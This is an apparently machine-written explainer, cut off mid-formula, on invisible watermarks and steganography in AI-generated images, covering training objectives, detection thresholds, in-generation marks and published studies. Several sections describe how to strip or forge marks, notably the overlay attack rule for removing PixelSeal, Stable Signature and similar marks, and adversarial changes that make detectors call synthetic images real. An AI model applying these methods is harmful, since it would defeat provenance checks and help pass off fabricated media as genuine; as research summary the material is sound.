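# Imperceptible encoding in AI-generated media: marking origin and evading detection

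## What it means to hide a signal in media, and what it is used for

Digital images, video and sound are long lists of numbers, and people do not notice small changes to most of them. A program can therefore write information into a picture by shifting its pixel values slightly, and a matching program can read it back. Engineers have worked on this since the 1990s, for a long time mainly to trace copies and protect copyright. With the arrival of AI image generators, the main purpose has become to record that a machine made a picture. Google alone had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, as Rijo reports in *Explaining SynthID* (2026).

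When an image generator produces a photograph of a flooded street from a line of text, people can alter the picture in four ways without leaving a visible trace. The company that runs the generator can add a watermark, an imperceptible signal that a matching program can later recognise, to record the picture's origin. A user can hide a message in it for one recipient and post it in public, where everybody else sees only a street. Someone who wants to pass the picture off as news can alter it so that the company's program no longer finds the watermark. The same person can also add an adversarial perturbation, a small, deliberately computed change that makes a classifier give the wrong answer, so that software that looks for AI-made images labels this one as real. Each alteration changes the pixels by amounts that affect a program's output but that people can't see, and much the same training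 method can produce all four.

### The parts of a watermarking system

A watermarking system has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an image and returns a nearly identical one that contains a signal. The decoder takes any image, marked or not, and reads any signal it can find. Some watermarks show only that they are present, but most also carry a payload, a string of bits such as a code for the model or customer behind the image. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's system. Google offers partners a version that fits 136 bits into an image of 512 by 512 pixels. Its decoder scores the presence of a mark separately from the payload, so it may still detect a mark when the payload is damaged. Google adds its watermark to finished images, a method called post-hoc watermarking. Other developers have built in-generation watermarks, which form as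 the model makes the image.

Because the decoder's score is continuous, the operator has to choose a detection threshold above which an image counts as marked. The true-positive rate is the share of marked images that the program flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of unmarked images that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a true-positive rate means little without the corresponding false-positive rate. Gowal and colleagues hold the false-positive rate at 0.1% when they compare systems.

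Payload recovery is usually measured by bit accuracy, the share of bits that the decoder reads correctly; guessing gives 50%. Even when bit accuracy is high, the decoder can fail to recover the whole payload. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, tested PixelSeal, a 256-bit watermark from Meta, on 85 images. At one setting, the decoder read 98.8% of the bits correctly after ordinary JPEG compression but recovered the whole payload in only 31.8% of images. Near-complete agreement is enough for a verifier who already knows which payload to expect, but one who has to read an unknown serial number needs either every bit to be correct or an error-correcting code, which adds extra bits that the program can use to repair misread ones.

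A watermark also has to withstand deliberate attacks. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes robustness, the ability to survive compression, cropping and attempts at removal, from security, which means that only authorised parties can embed and verify the mark. A watermark can be robust without being secure. If an attacker can copy a robust mark from a genuine output onto a fabricated picture, its robustness helps the attacker. This is called forgery, which means making a watermark detector accept media that the watermark's owner never marked.

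### Steganography, signed metadata and AI-media detectors

Steganography means hiding a message so that outsiders cannot tell there is one. The user who posts the flooded street for a single recipient fails as soon as an observer can tell that the picture carries a message, even if the observer cannot read it. Watermarks do not need this secrecy. AI companies say openly that they mark their output, and Gowal and colleagues remark that a watermark's operator may not care whether the public knows about it.

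Under C2PA, an open industry standard, software attaches signed metadata to a picture file, recording its origin and edits. This record, known as content credentials, is cryptographically tied to the file's exact bytes. Kazempourradi and colleagues explain that saving the picture in another format, resizing it, taking a screenshot or uploading it to a platform can strip the record or make it invalid. A watermark is embedded in the pixels and can survive these changes, but it holds far less information. Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026), in *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*, point out that a payload of a few dozen bits is in practice an identifier pointing to an external database, and is no longer useful if access to that database is lost. The two methods are therefore complementary, since the watermark can be used to find a stored copy of the more detailed record.

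An AI-media detector is a classifier that guesses from the content whether media is synthetic. Unlike a watermark detector, it can flag images that nobody marked, so it needs no cooperation from whoever built the generator. Its weakness is its error rate. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) report that the best classifier they knew of caught half of all generated images while wrongly flagging about one real image in a hundred. They calculate that a platform receiving a billion images a day would have to wrongly flag 10 million of them to catch half of the synthetic ones. Generators and classifiers have both changed since then, but in 2025 Gowal and colleagues still rated such detectors as generally less reliable than watermarks. They also noted that knowing a picture is synthetic does not identify the system it came from, a limitation that better accuracy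 would not remove.

### Invisibility, robustness and payload

Designers want a mark that nobody can see, that survives everyday handling and that carries many bits, but each of these comes at the expense of the other two. Bistroń and Piotrowski explain that lossy compression saves space by discarding faint, fine-grained detail that people barely notice. A signal is easiest to hide in that same detail, so the least visible mark is the most exposed to compression, and the designer can make it more robust only by making it stronger. In a scheme that gives each bit its own patch of the image, adding bits shrinks the patches, which leaves the decoder less to work with because it relies on the signal's strength multiplied by the patch's size.

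Kazempourradi and colleagues measured the trade-off within a single network by varying PixelSeal's strength. They measured the change to the picture as a peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where a higher figure means a smaller change. The third column below converts this into the typical shift in a pixel's value on a scale from 0 to 255.

| PixelSeal strength | Signal-to-noise ratio | Typical pixel shift | Bits read correctly after JPEG | Images with the whole payload right |
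|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.6 dB | about 0.7 | 90.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.2 | 45.9 dB | about 1.3 | 99.8% | 76.5% |
| 0.4 | 40.1 dB | about 2.5 | 99.9% | 87.1% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first doubling, and extra strength can even reduce accuracy. When the researchers raised the strength of Video Seal, a related watermark, from 0.4 to 1.1, its bit accuracy on compressed video fell from 100% to 95.4%. They suggest that the video codec damages strong signals too, and that the decoder was not trained on signals that strong.

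Longer messages are harder to recover. *MetaSeal* (2025) reports that HiDDeN, an early neural watermark, correctly recovers 98.7% of a 32-bit message but only about 50% of a 512-bit one, which is no better than guessing. ChunkySeal, a much larger recent network, carries 1,024 bits. In tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues, it still read 93.4% of them after JPEG compression, but it recovered the complete message for only 3.5% of images.

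Gesny and Giboulot (2026) argue in *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* that current designs waste much of their capacity. They raised the maximum from 256 bits to 656 by changing how the bits enter and leave the network, while keeping its architecture. The direction of the trade-off is well established, but the current figures reflect particular designs and may fall short of any real limit.

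Invisibility is the hardest of the three to measure. Automatic scores such as the signal-to-noise ratio average over the whole picture and can miss a small but obvious blemish, so Google relies on human raters. For each watermark they compared, Gowal and colleagues collected 10,000 ratings on 1,000 generated images, half on marked and half on unmarked versions, and asked the raters to look for visible flaws. StegaStamp, a 2019 watermark that is among the most robust against noise and compression, added the most flaws. Two others scored well on the automatic measures but badly with the raters. Watermarks are also harder to hide in flat logos, sparse drawings and black-and-white pictures, which have little texture. Leaving the worst cases unmarked can allow a better trade-off for all other images.

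### A worked example: 41 matching bits out of 48

Suppose that a company gives its image generator a payload of 48 bits. To test a picture, the decoder reads 48 bits from it, and the company counts how many agree with its own. An unmarked picture also yields 48 bits, because the decoder always returns something. If those bits behave like fair coins, about 24 will agree by luck. Fernandez and colleagues wanted fewer than one false alarm in a million and required 41 matches. The chance of reaching 41 by luck is the number of 48-bit strings that agree with the payload in at least 41 places, divided by the number of all such strings:

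P(at least 41 of 48) = 87,825,941 / 2⁴⁸ ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁷

That is about 3 in 10 million. Requiring only 40 matches would wrongly flag 1.7 in a million, so 41 is the lowest threshold that meets the target. On a platform with a billion unmarked images a day, a threshold of 41 would produce roughly 300 false alarms, compared with 10 million from the 2023 classifier.

Under the same rule, a modest drop in bit accuracy can prevent most detections. If compression leaves the decoder with 90% bit accuracy and the errors are independent, about 90% of marked pictures still reach 41 matches. At 80% bit accuracy, only about 23% do.

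The threshold depends on the task. A company that gives each of 1,000 customers a separate payload runs 1,000 comparisons on every picture, and each one could match by chance. Fernandez and colleagues raise the requirement to 44 matching bits for that case. Longer payloads need a smaller share of matching bits, because the share that matches by chance varies less over many bits. For a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, *VideoMarkBench* (2025) gives thresholds of 27 out of 32 bits (84%) and 67 out of 96 (70%). A 16-bit payload cannot meet a target of one in a million on matching alone, because all 16 bits match by chance about 15 times in a million.

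This arithmetic assumes that the bits behave like fair coin flips, but Gowal and colleagues warn that bits from real decoders usually do not. They cite Fernandez and colleagues, who ran their own decoder on unmarked images and found that one bit came out as 1 in 95% of cases. If a company's payload has a 1 in that position, an unmarked image will almost always match it there. If four of the 48 bits always matched the payload, the 41-match rule would mistake 2.7 in a million unmarked pictures for marked ones, more than eight times the rate for fair coins. Bits that tend to flip together can also distort the odds.

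Designers can correct for much of this. Fernandez and colleagues added a final step that removes each bit's average bias and the correlations between bits. The worst bit was still biased, averaging 0.68, but the false positive rate on 1.4 million unmarked photographs matched the formula almost perfectly and fell slightly below it at the lowest rates. *LaWa* (2024) reports a similar result for another 48-bit watermark. Across a million messages read from unmarked images, false positives stayed below the theoretical rate at every threshold above 33. The fair-coin formula can therefore be a good approximation, but it needs to be checked for each decoder.

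Instead of using the formula, Google's engineers set aside a large collection of unmarked images, run the decoder on all of them, and count how many score at least as high as the picture under test. If 5 out of 9,999 do, the picture's p-value is (5 + 1) / (9,999 + 1), or 0.06%, and an operator who tolerates 0.1% false positives would flag it. This calibration doesn't need the coin-flip assumption, but it does need many images similar to those the detector will be used on. Guaranteeing a false positive rate of at most one in a million takes about a million held-out images.

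The rule for deciding whether a watermark is present can matter as much as the decoder that reads its bits. Adobe's TrustMark watermark has a detector that reports a mark whenever its error-correcting code can repair the bits it reads into a valid payload. Random bits sometimes meet that condition. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that the detectors for TrustMark's four variants reported a mark in between 5.9% and 15.3% of unmarked images. When they compared the same bits with one expected payload and required at least 74 of 100 to match, there were no false alarms, although a sample of 85 images cannot by itself rule out a rate of a few per cent.

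### From spread spectrum to learned encoders

*Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia* (Cox, Kilian and colleagues, 1997) adapted a radio technique that spreads a narrow signal over a wide band. It spread a faint pseudo-random pattern over the components that matter most to how a picture looks, so that removing the pattern would spoil the picture. Later designers refined such hand-designed schemes but could not make one mark survive every geometric change. A scheme that withstood rotation and scaling, for instance, lost its resistance to cropping. HiDDeN (2018) instead trained two neural networks together, one to hide the bits and the other to recover them from distorted copies. It hid 30 bits in images of 128 by 128 pixels. *StegaStamp* (2019) reached 100 bits in images of 400 by 400, and its marks could survive printing and re-photographing. Adobe's TrustMark, Meta's Seal family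 and Google's SynthID use the same approach. Training on cropped and scaled copies made these systems resistant to both changes, a combination the hand-designed schemes had lacked. Gesny and Giboulot doubt that learning brought much else. In their account, the older schemes seem to handle compression and filtering about as well and are far less vulnerable to attack, partly because they used a secret key, which most of the learned systems dropped.

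## How one training method serves both marking and evasion

Engineers who train an encoder and a decoder together solve almost the same problem as anyone who wants to remove or forge the resulting watermark.

### Training the encoder and decoder together

Before training, the encoder adds meaningless noise and the decoder's output is no better than chance. In each training cycle, the program picks an image and a random string of bits, and the encoder uses them to compute a small change to each pixel. The program adds these changes to the image and edits the result at random, for instance by compressing, cropping or blurring it. The decoder then estimates each bit from the edited copy alone. The program measures how far these estimates are from the true bits, and how far the marked image is from the original. It works backward through these steps to calculate how each weight in the two networks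 contributed to both errors, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce them. Over many cycles, the encoder produces fewer signals that the edits destroy, and the decoder gets better at reading those that survive.

Dong, Li and Wang (2026), in *Residual Transferability in Neural Image Watermarking*, write the combined error as a weighted sum:

total error = λ₁ × (message error after the edits) + λ₂ × (difference from the original image)

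The designer chooses λ₁ and λ₂, and a larger λ₂ makes the mark fainter and more fragile. The image term penalizes visible changes, so an encoder can reduce it to zero by adding no mark. This is a reason to introduce the term late in training. *Signpost Watermarking* (Agarwal, Asnani and Collomosse, 2026) describes such a schedule at Adobe. The team trained on a single image until the decoder read 90% of the bits, then switched to the full collection. They turned on the random edits at 95%, and at 98% they began raising the penalty for visible changes over 100,000 steps.

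Gowal and colleagues state the task for Google's SynthID-Image as an optimisation problem. For a mark that is either present or absent, it reads:

minimise over f and g: E[ ℓ(g(f(x)), +1) + ℓ(g(x), −1) ], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is an image and f is the encoder, so f(x) is the marked image. The decoder g outputs +1 for marked and −1 for unmarked. The loss ℓ is a penalty for wrong outputs, and it appears twice because the decoder can miss a mark or detect one in an unmarked image. E is the average over the images Google might want to mark. The function d measures how different two images look, and ε is the largest difference the designers allow. Training searches for the encoder and decoder that give the lowest average penalty while staying within this limit.

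To make the mark robust, Gowal and colleagues insert a random edit τ before the decoder, on marked and unmarked images alike, and average over edits too. With a payload, the problem becomes:

minimise over f and g: E[ ℓ(g(τ(f(x, c))), c) ], under the same limit on visible change

The payload c is a string of C bits, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The encoder now takes c as a second input, and the decoder has to return all of it.

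Engineers can't train directly on a count of wrong answers, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the count the same. Google instead trains on a smooth penalty and sets the detection threshold afterwards. Averaging over edits is a more serious weakness, because a system that does well on random edits can still fail on the one an attacker picks. Designers could train against the worst edit instead, but Gowal and colleagues call this largely unsolved. They aim for robustness to the worst edit only against attackers with limited information and computing power.

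### HiDDeN: secrecy and robustness from one architecture

*HiDDeN* (Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018) showed that one architecture could serve both steganography and watermarking. Its encoder copies the whole message to every pixel position, so any part of the picture can carry any bit. Its decoder averages its output over all positions, so it can read a crop of any size. A third network, the adversary, receives original and encoded images and estimates which ones contain a message. The encoder's error rises when the adversary is right, so training pushes the encoder towards changes that are hard to detect.

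For steganography, Zhu and colleagues switched off the simulated edits and hid 52 bits in each patch of 16 by 16 grey pixels. They then tested secrecy with a separate program that detects hidden messages. Given the encoder's trained weights, the program separated clean images from message-bearing ones with 98% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, when it was given five other encoders with the same design and training data but different random starting points. On the same test, its accuracy against three hand-designed methods was between 68% and 70%. The trained weights thus worked much like a secret key, although the result rests on a single detection program and 250 clean and 250 message-bearing images per method.

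For watermarking, Zhu and colleagues put the simulated edits back into training. JPEG compression rounds numbers, and the training program cannot trace errors back through rounding, so they used a smooth imitation of JPEG that discards fine detail. An encoder trained without edits dropped to 50% bit accuracy after real JPEG compression, while one trained on the imitation reached 85%. The payload was still not usable at 85%, because fewer than one 30-bit message in 100 would arrive intact if errors were independent.

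Training for robustness also made the mark stronger and easier to see. In the brightness channel, the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 44.6 dB when the model trained without edits to 30.1 dB when it trained with the JPEG imitation. A single model trained on all the edits did almost as well as models trained on one edit each. When only a square of the marked image remained and original pixels filled the rest, it read 94% of the bits, compared with 97% for the model trained on that edit alone. HiDDeN did better than Digimarc, a commercial watermark, under cropping, but worse under edits that act on fine detail, such as compression.

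### The same search with the score pushed down

HiDDeN grew out of research on adversarial perturbations. Zhu and colleagues reasoned that if invisible changes can make a network give a wrong answer, similar changes should be able to carry information.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had fixed the most that any pixel may change, ε, and looked for the change within that limit that most increases a classifier's error. Their approximate answer is:

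η = ε × sign(∇J)

J is the classifier's error, and ∇J measures how fast that error rises as each pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel's brightness changes by the full allowance, up or down. An allowance of about the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image was enough to make GoogLeNet, an image classifier, mislabel a photograph.

Such small changes matter because they add up. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and sums the results. If every pixel value changes by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, the sum grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights. The effect therefore increases with the number of pixels, even though ε stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "accidental steganography", since the classifier responds to a faint signal that happens to match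 its weights, even when other signals are much stronger.

*Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017) compares fooling a classifier with removing a watermark. The attacker looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier output a chosen wrong label, or the smallest change that makes the detector miss the watermark. Mathematically, these are the same problem. SynthID's objective also limits the visible change, but it raises the decoder's score on the altered image instead of lowering it. An attacker who wants synthetic media to pass as real can likewise search for the smallest change that makes an AI-media detector classify it as real.

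The owner still has more freedom than the attacker, who faces a finished detector and can change only the image. During training, the owner can adjust both the encoder and the decoder to suit each other. The attacker also needs some information about the detector. Quiring and colleagues explain that an attacker can use a numerical score to see which changes bring the image closer to the detector's decision boundary. If the detector returns only yes or no, the attacker must find the boundary by trial, which takes many more queries.

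### A toy watermark

A watermark simple enough to calculate by hand can show marking, stripping and forgery as one operation. Let the owner's secret be a pattern w with one entry for each pixel of a grey image of 512 by 512. Half the entries are +1 and half are −1, in random order. To mark an image x, the owner adds w, which makes each pixel one grey level brighter or darker. To test an image y, the owner multiplies each pixel by the matching entry of w and adds up the products, written ⟨y, w⟩. *Audio Watermarking over the Air With Modulated Self-Correlation* (2019) splits this kind of score into three parts, where n is any noise picked up on the way:

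⟨y, w⟩ = ⟨x, w⟩ + ⟨n, w⟩ + ⟨w, w⟩

The last part comes from the watermark. Each product is 1, so the 262,144 pixels contribute 262,144. The first part comes from the picture. If its pixel values are independent and spread around their average by 50 grey levels, the random signs mostly cancel and leave a sum of typical size 50 × √262,144, or 25,600. Leaving noise aside, the watermark therefore lifts the score by

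262,144 / 25,600 = 512 / 50 ≈ 10.2 standard deviations

A threshold of 5.1, halfway between the typical scores of unmarked and marked images, would wrongly flag about 1.5 unmarked images in 10 million and miss marked ones at the same rate. Yet the watermark leaves a signal-to-noise ratio of about 48 dB, similar to the faint PixelSeal settings described earlier. The watermark's contribution grows with the number of pixels, while the picture's grows only with the square root of that number, so an aligned 256-by-256 crop would score half as much.

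Anyone who learns w can subtract it from a marked image. This lowers the score by 10.2 and restores the original image exactly, except for pixels that had already reached pure black or white. Adding w to a press photograph raises its score by 10.2, and the detector then identifies the photograph as the owner's. This forgery can't be distinguished from a genuine mark by its score, because the owner also marks images by adding w.

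An attacker who doesn't know w can barely change the score by adding a random pattern of the same strength. The pattern's products with w mostly cancel, typically shifting the score by 512 / 25,600, or 0.02 standard deviations. A second owner's independent pattern would disturb the first mark just as little. But shifting the picture by one pixel nearly eliminates the toy watermark's contribution to the score, because each entry of w is then multiplied by the wrong pixel.

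### Binding the mark to the picture

Averaging many marked images can also reveal a fixed pattern. If an attacker averages 2,500 unrelated pictures that carry w, the pictures' own variation shrinks from 50 grey levels to about one, the same size as the pattern. A learned encoder can avoid this by fitting each mark to its image, but the basic objective doesn't require it to. The objective penalises misread bits and visible changes, and a fixed pattern can keep both low.

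Dong and colleagues measured how far five learned watermarks behave like such a stamp. For each of five messages, they took the exact differences between marked and unmarked versions of 100 images, averaged them, and added the result to 100 unrelated images. They then scored how well the decoder recovered the message, from 0 (chance) to 1 (every bit correct). CIN scored 1.00, VINE 0.99 and MBRS 0.98, so their marks transfer almost perfectly. HiDDeN scored 0.28, a bit accuracy of 64%, and RivaGAN scored 0.08.

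Dong and colleagues then altered the architectures to find out why some marks transfer more easily than others. HiDDeN mixes the message with local image features at every position, and removing this design made its marks far more transferable. Adding the design to systems with transferable marks made their marks less transferable. RivaGAN varies its mark according to the content of the image, and its marks also became easy to transfer when a fixed pattern replaced that mechanism. The systems with transferable marks reached high accuracy after training on relatively few images, which suggests that a stamp is easier to learn.

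Gowal and colleagues at Google add loss functions during training to reduce the chance that a mark taken from one image will work on another. They also want similar but non-identical images to get different marks, so that an attacker cannot predict them. But the same prompt and random seed should always give the same marked image, because otherwise an attacker could generate it repeatedly and compare the copies. For systems already in use, Dong and colleagues propose combining the payload with a code computed from the image, which the decoder recomputes when it checks the mark. In their tests on CIN, VINE and MBRS, this cut the average success rate of copied marks to below 0.25%.

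These defences make it harder to copy a mark from one picture to another, but they do not stop someone who can run the encoder, because the encoder will fit a new mark to any picture.

### Watermarks that erase watermarks

In *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026) argue that embedding a watermark and removing one are "nearly identical optimisation problems", so a watermark encoder should be good at attacking other watermarks. They marked 500 images from each of two collections, MS-COCO and DiffusionDB, with each of eight watermarks, then applied a second watermark as the attack. Six of the eight were post-hoc watermarks that could serve as attackers, which gave 96 combinations of first watermark, attacker and collection. All payloads and keys were random, and the attack needed no access to the first watermark's key or decoder.

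A second watermark from the same method defeated StegaStamp, Pixel Seal (written PixelSeal in the earlier examples) and Video Seal. Overlays from other methods had less effect, although ZoDiac, which rebuilds the image with a diffusion model as it marks it, partly suppressed Pixel Seal. ZoDiac was also the only overlay that removed the two in-generation watermarks, Tree-Ring and Stable Signature. It hid WAM, a 32-bit watermark from Meta, in some images but not others. A second WAM mark damaged the payload more consistently but left the mark easier to detect.

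From these results, Bulychev and colleagues concluded that an attacker should apply ZoDiac over an in-generation watermark, but reapply the original method over a post-hoc one. They also trained a classifier to identify the watermark, since an attacker may not know which one an image contains. The table shows the results when the overlay was chosen using the classifier's prediction. Detection rates are at a 1% false positive rate, and bit accuracies are for MS-COCO.

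| First watermark | Overlay under the rule | Bits read correctly, before and after | Still detected, MS-COCO | Still detected, DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Seal | Pixel Seal | 99.9% → 51.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Stable Signature | ZoDiac | 98.1% → 53.5% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Video Seal | Video Seal | 99.8% → 52.0% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| StegaStamp | StegaStamp | 99.8% → 59.2% | 22.2% | 21.8% |
| Tree-Ring | ZoDiac | no payload | 28.0% | 37.0% |
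| ZoDiac | ZoDiac | no payload | 46.4% | 29.4% |
| WAM | WAM | 99.9% → 70.7% | 86.2% | 87.4% |
| RoSteALS | RoSteALS | 99.4% → 74.9% | 99.2% | 98.0% |

Bulychev and colleagues found that bit accuracy fell by between 25% and 48%. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so a 48% loss leaves almost nothing to read. RoSteALS had the smallest loss. Its error-correcting code can't repair a message with a quarter of its 100 bits wrong, so the payload is lost, but the mark is still detectable because about 75 bits match the expected payload. An unmarked image would match that many by chance only about 3 times in 10 million.

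ZoDiac is a less certain exception. Bulychev and colleagues write that no overlay brought its detection rate below 50%, but they also report end-to-end rates of 46% and 29%. Either way, it held up better against its own overlay than Pixel Seal or Video Seal did.

The classifier named the right category for 95.3% of held-out DiffusionDB images and 87.8% of MS-COCO images. It often confused Tree-Ring with ZoDiac, but this did not harm the attack because the rule prescribes the same overlay for both. It was much worse at recognising unmarked images, and wrongly reported a watermark in about a third of those from MS-COCO. It recognised only 7% of unmarked images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, a newer generator. It can only label an image as unmarked or as carrying one of the eight watermarks it was trained on, so these figures are weak evidence about a proprietary watermark whose encoder the attacker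 cannot run.

The overlaid watermark also carries its own readable message, so whoever marks the image last can dispute who made it. When the two watermarks came from different methods, the new payload was read with about 99% bit accuracy. When both came from the same method, accuracy fell to 83% for RoSteALS and 78% for WAM but stayed at 99% for the other methods with a payload.

In the toy example, a second pattern barely disturbed the first because each owner had an independent key. Most learned watermarks have no key, so a second application probably writes its bits into the same features as the first. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a larger scale by overlaying 26 post-hoc watermarks on 32 watermarks. Most methods lost their first mark when the same method was applied again. Methods with a key could survive if the second key was different, and DCT CAISS, a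 spread-spectrum scheme, resisted its own overlay best. Overlays from a different method usually did little damage, except to marks that were already weak.

Agarwal and colleagues found much the same when they paired different image watermarks. PixelSeal kept at least 99.8% of its bits under every overlay they tried. Some pairings did more damage. A watermark called ZOETROPE, for example, cut the bit accuracy of one TrustMark variant from 99.6% to 72.3%. Overlays are therefore not a dependable way to remove watermarks in general, but they are dangerous when an attacker can identify the watermarking method and run its encoder.

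The two large studies seem to disagree about in-generation marks. Abud and colleagues found them practically immune to overlays, and Stable Signature even withstood an encoder built for the same decoder. Bulychev and colleagues removed them, but only with ZoDiac. Rebuilding the picture may alone explain the loss of Stable Signature's mark, because simple regeneration attacks lowered detection to about the same level. Regeneration at similar strength left Tree-Ring detectable in more than 90% of MS-COCO images, so its removal must have another cause. ZoDiac writes a ring-shaped pattern into the same part of the diffusion model's internal representation that Tree-Ring uses, and probably overwrites Tree-Ring's mark.

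### Where the symmetry ends

In the toy example, the owner's only advantage is knowing the secret pattern. A learned watermark without a key has a similar secret only while its weights stay private, as the fall from 98% to 50% in HiDDeN's secrecy test suggests, so publishing the encoder removes that advantage. Bulychev and colleagues made all their overlays with freely available encoders. A company that keeps its encoder on its own servers can also control how people use it. *WaterVIB* (2026) describes a service that refuses to mark an image in which it already detects a watermark. This check stops an attacker from overwriting a mark through the service, but not with an encoder they can download and run themselves.

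The owner also decides how the detector answers. Quiring and colleagues built a detector that answers randomly when a submitted image doesn't resemble an ordinary edit of the marked picture. In trials on 50 photographs with a simple additive watermark, a well-chosen limit on what counted as an ordinary edit kept the mark detectable after a repeated-query attack. When they set the limit too loosely, the attack succeeded again.

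Owners can train for known attacks as well. Agarwal and colleagues treated later watermarks as another kind of edit and placed four existing encoders between their own encoder and decoder during training. Their mark kept at least 99% of its bits under each of those four overlays, but only 87.1% under ZOETROPE, which they had left out of training.

In an early experiment on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues created perturbations that caused a classifier to mislabel 89.4% of images. Training a classifier on such perturbations reduced the error rate to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it between 86% and 90%, because random changes rarely point in the direction that causes errors. For the same reason, training a watermark on random edits does little to protect it against a deliberate attacker.

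Gowal and colleagues explain that Google can update its decoder at any time to address new attacks, and can adjust its decision threshold without retraining. It has much less freedom to change the encoder, because it cannot re-mark images already in circulation and has to keep detecting the version they carry. If attackers learn to extract or copy that version's marks, a new encoder protects only images made afterward. As versions accumulate, the detector has to check for each of them, so forgers can keep exploiting a weakness in an old version long after Google has replaced it.

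## Marks made during generation, and messages only a key holder can find

A post-hoc watermark is added to a finished picture, so anyone who has the unmarked original can find the mark by subtracting one from the other. An in-generation watermark is added as the picture is made, so there is no unmarked original to compare. Most in-generation designs control the random numbers from which the model makes the picture and leave the model itself unchanged.

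### From noise to picture and back

A diffusion model starts with an array of random numbers drawn from the standard normal distribution, a bell curve, and turns it into a picture by removing noise. At each step, a neural network uses the prompt to estimate the noise in the array, and the program removes part of it. Stable Diffusion, the open model on which researchers have tested most of these watermarks, works on a compressed form of the picture, with 16,384 numbers for a 512-by-512-pixel image. After about 50 steps, a second network, the latent decoder, turns these numbers into pixels.

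With a deterministic sampling method such as DDIM, the same noise and prompt always produce the same picture. Each step is a short calculation:

x̂ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) × ε) / √aₜ

xₜ₋₁ = √aₜ₋₁ × x̂ + √(1 − aₜ₋₁) × ε

Here xₜ is the array with t steps left, ε is the network's estimate of the noise in it, and x̂ is the resulting guess at the clean picture. The fixed numbers aₜ set the balance between picture and noise, and they rise towards 1 as the picture emerges.

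A detector can run this calculation backwards. It compresses the image into 16,384 numbers and replaces t − 1 with t + 1 in the second line, so that each step adds noise back. The result is approximate because each step needs the noise estimate for the noisier array it will produce, and the detector has to use the estimate for the current array instead. The detector also does not have the prompt, but Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, ran the inversion with an empty prompt and recovered the starting noise closely enough to find a pattern they had placed in it.

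### Tree-Ring: a pattern in the noise

Wen and colleagues take the Fourier transform of the starting noise, which describes it as a sum of waves, and overwrite the lowest-frequency waves with a secret pattern of concentric rings. They then transform the noise back and generate the picture as usual. To test an image, the detector runs the generation process backwards to estimate the starting noise, takes its Fourier transform and measures how far the result is from the secret pattern.

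The rings protect the mark against rotation, because turning a picture also turns its Fourier transform, and a ring looks the same after a turn. When Wen and colleagues rotated pictures by 75 degrees, the detector scored a marked picture above an unmarked one 93.5% of the time with rings, but only 48.6% of the time with a random pattern. A disc of zeros did better, at 99.4%, but it differs most from ordinary noise, and every operator who uses it has the same key. At a 1% false-positive rate, the ring version detected every marked picture that hadn't been edited. Averaged over unedited pictures and six kinds of edit, it detected 69%, against 45% for RivaGAN, the strongest post-hoc watermark in the comparison.

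Tree-Ring carries no payload. An operator could try to give each user a different ring pattern, but *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) cites evidence that the detector has trouble telling patterns apart, so few are usable. *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* (2024) reports that the repeated pattern also leaves a faint ripple in the pictures that does not depend on their content, and describes using this ripple both to remove the mark and to forge it.

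### Gaussian Shading: bits that choose a region

A number from the standard normal distribution is equally likely to be positive or negative. If a random-looking bit decides the sign and the program draws the size at random, the number still follows the bell curve exactly. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Shading*, generalise this idea. They divide the curve into 2ˡ regions of equal probability and let l bits choose region i:

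z = Φ⁻¹((u + i) / 2ˡ)

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the curve. With one bit per value, i = 1 and u = 0.5 give z = 0.67. The detector recovers the region by rounding 2ˡ × Φ(z) down to a whole number, in this case 1.

The bits need to look random, so the operator first encrypts the payload, such as a customer number. Yang and colleagues use 256 bits and repeat each one 64 times to fill the 16,384 values. The detector takes a majority vote among the copies. If editing leaves each copy correct 60% of the time and the errors are independent, the vote still recovers about 95% of the bits. Longer payloads leave room for fewer copies of each bit. With 4,096 bits, accuracy was 94% on unedited pictures and 73% on edited ones, compared with 99.99% and 97% for 256 bits.

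Yang and colleagues prove that no efficient program can tell a marked picture from an unmarked one if the cipher is secure. Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024), in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, object that the proof covers only one picture at a time. If the operator reuses the key and payload, every picture starts from noise with the same 16,384 signs. Gunn and colleagues asked for a rose breaking through ice, and the flower appeared in the same place every time. An observer could also invert two pictures to estimate their starting noise and compare the signs. Two unrelated pictures agree in about 8,192 positions, with a standard deviation of 64, so 60% agreement, even from an imprecise inversion, would be more than 25 standard deviations above chance.

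This explains why Yang and colleagues measured no loss of quality while Gunn and colleagues found a clear one. According to Gunn's group, the published code appears to have drawn a new key for every picture, which hides the repetition.

### Undetectability

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Reject and Report*, give the stricter definition that covers many pictures. A tester who knows the model's weights but not the watermark key submits prompts, choosing each one in the light of earlier results, and receives either only marked pictures or only unmarked ones. The scheme is undetectable if every efficient tester satisfies

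| P(answers "marked" when marked) − P(answers "marked" when unmarked) | ≤ negl(λ)
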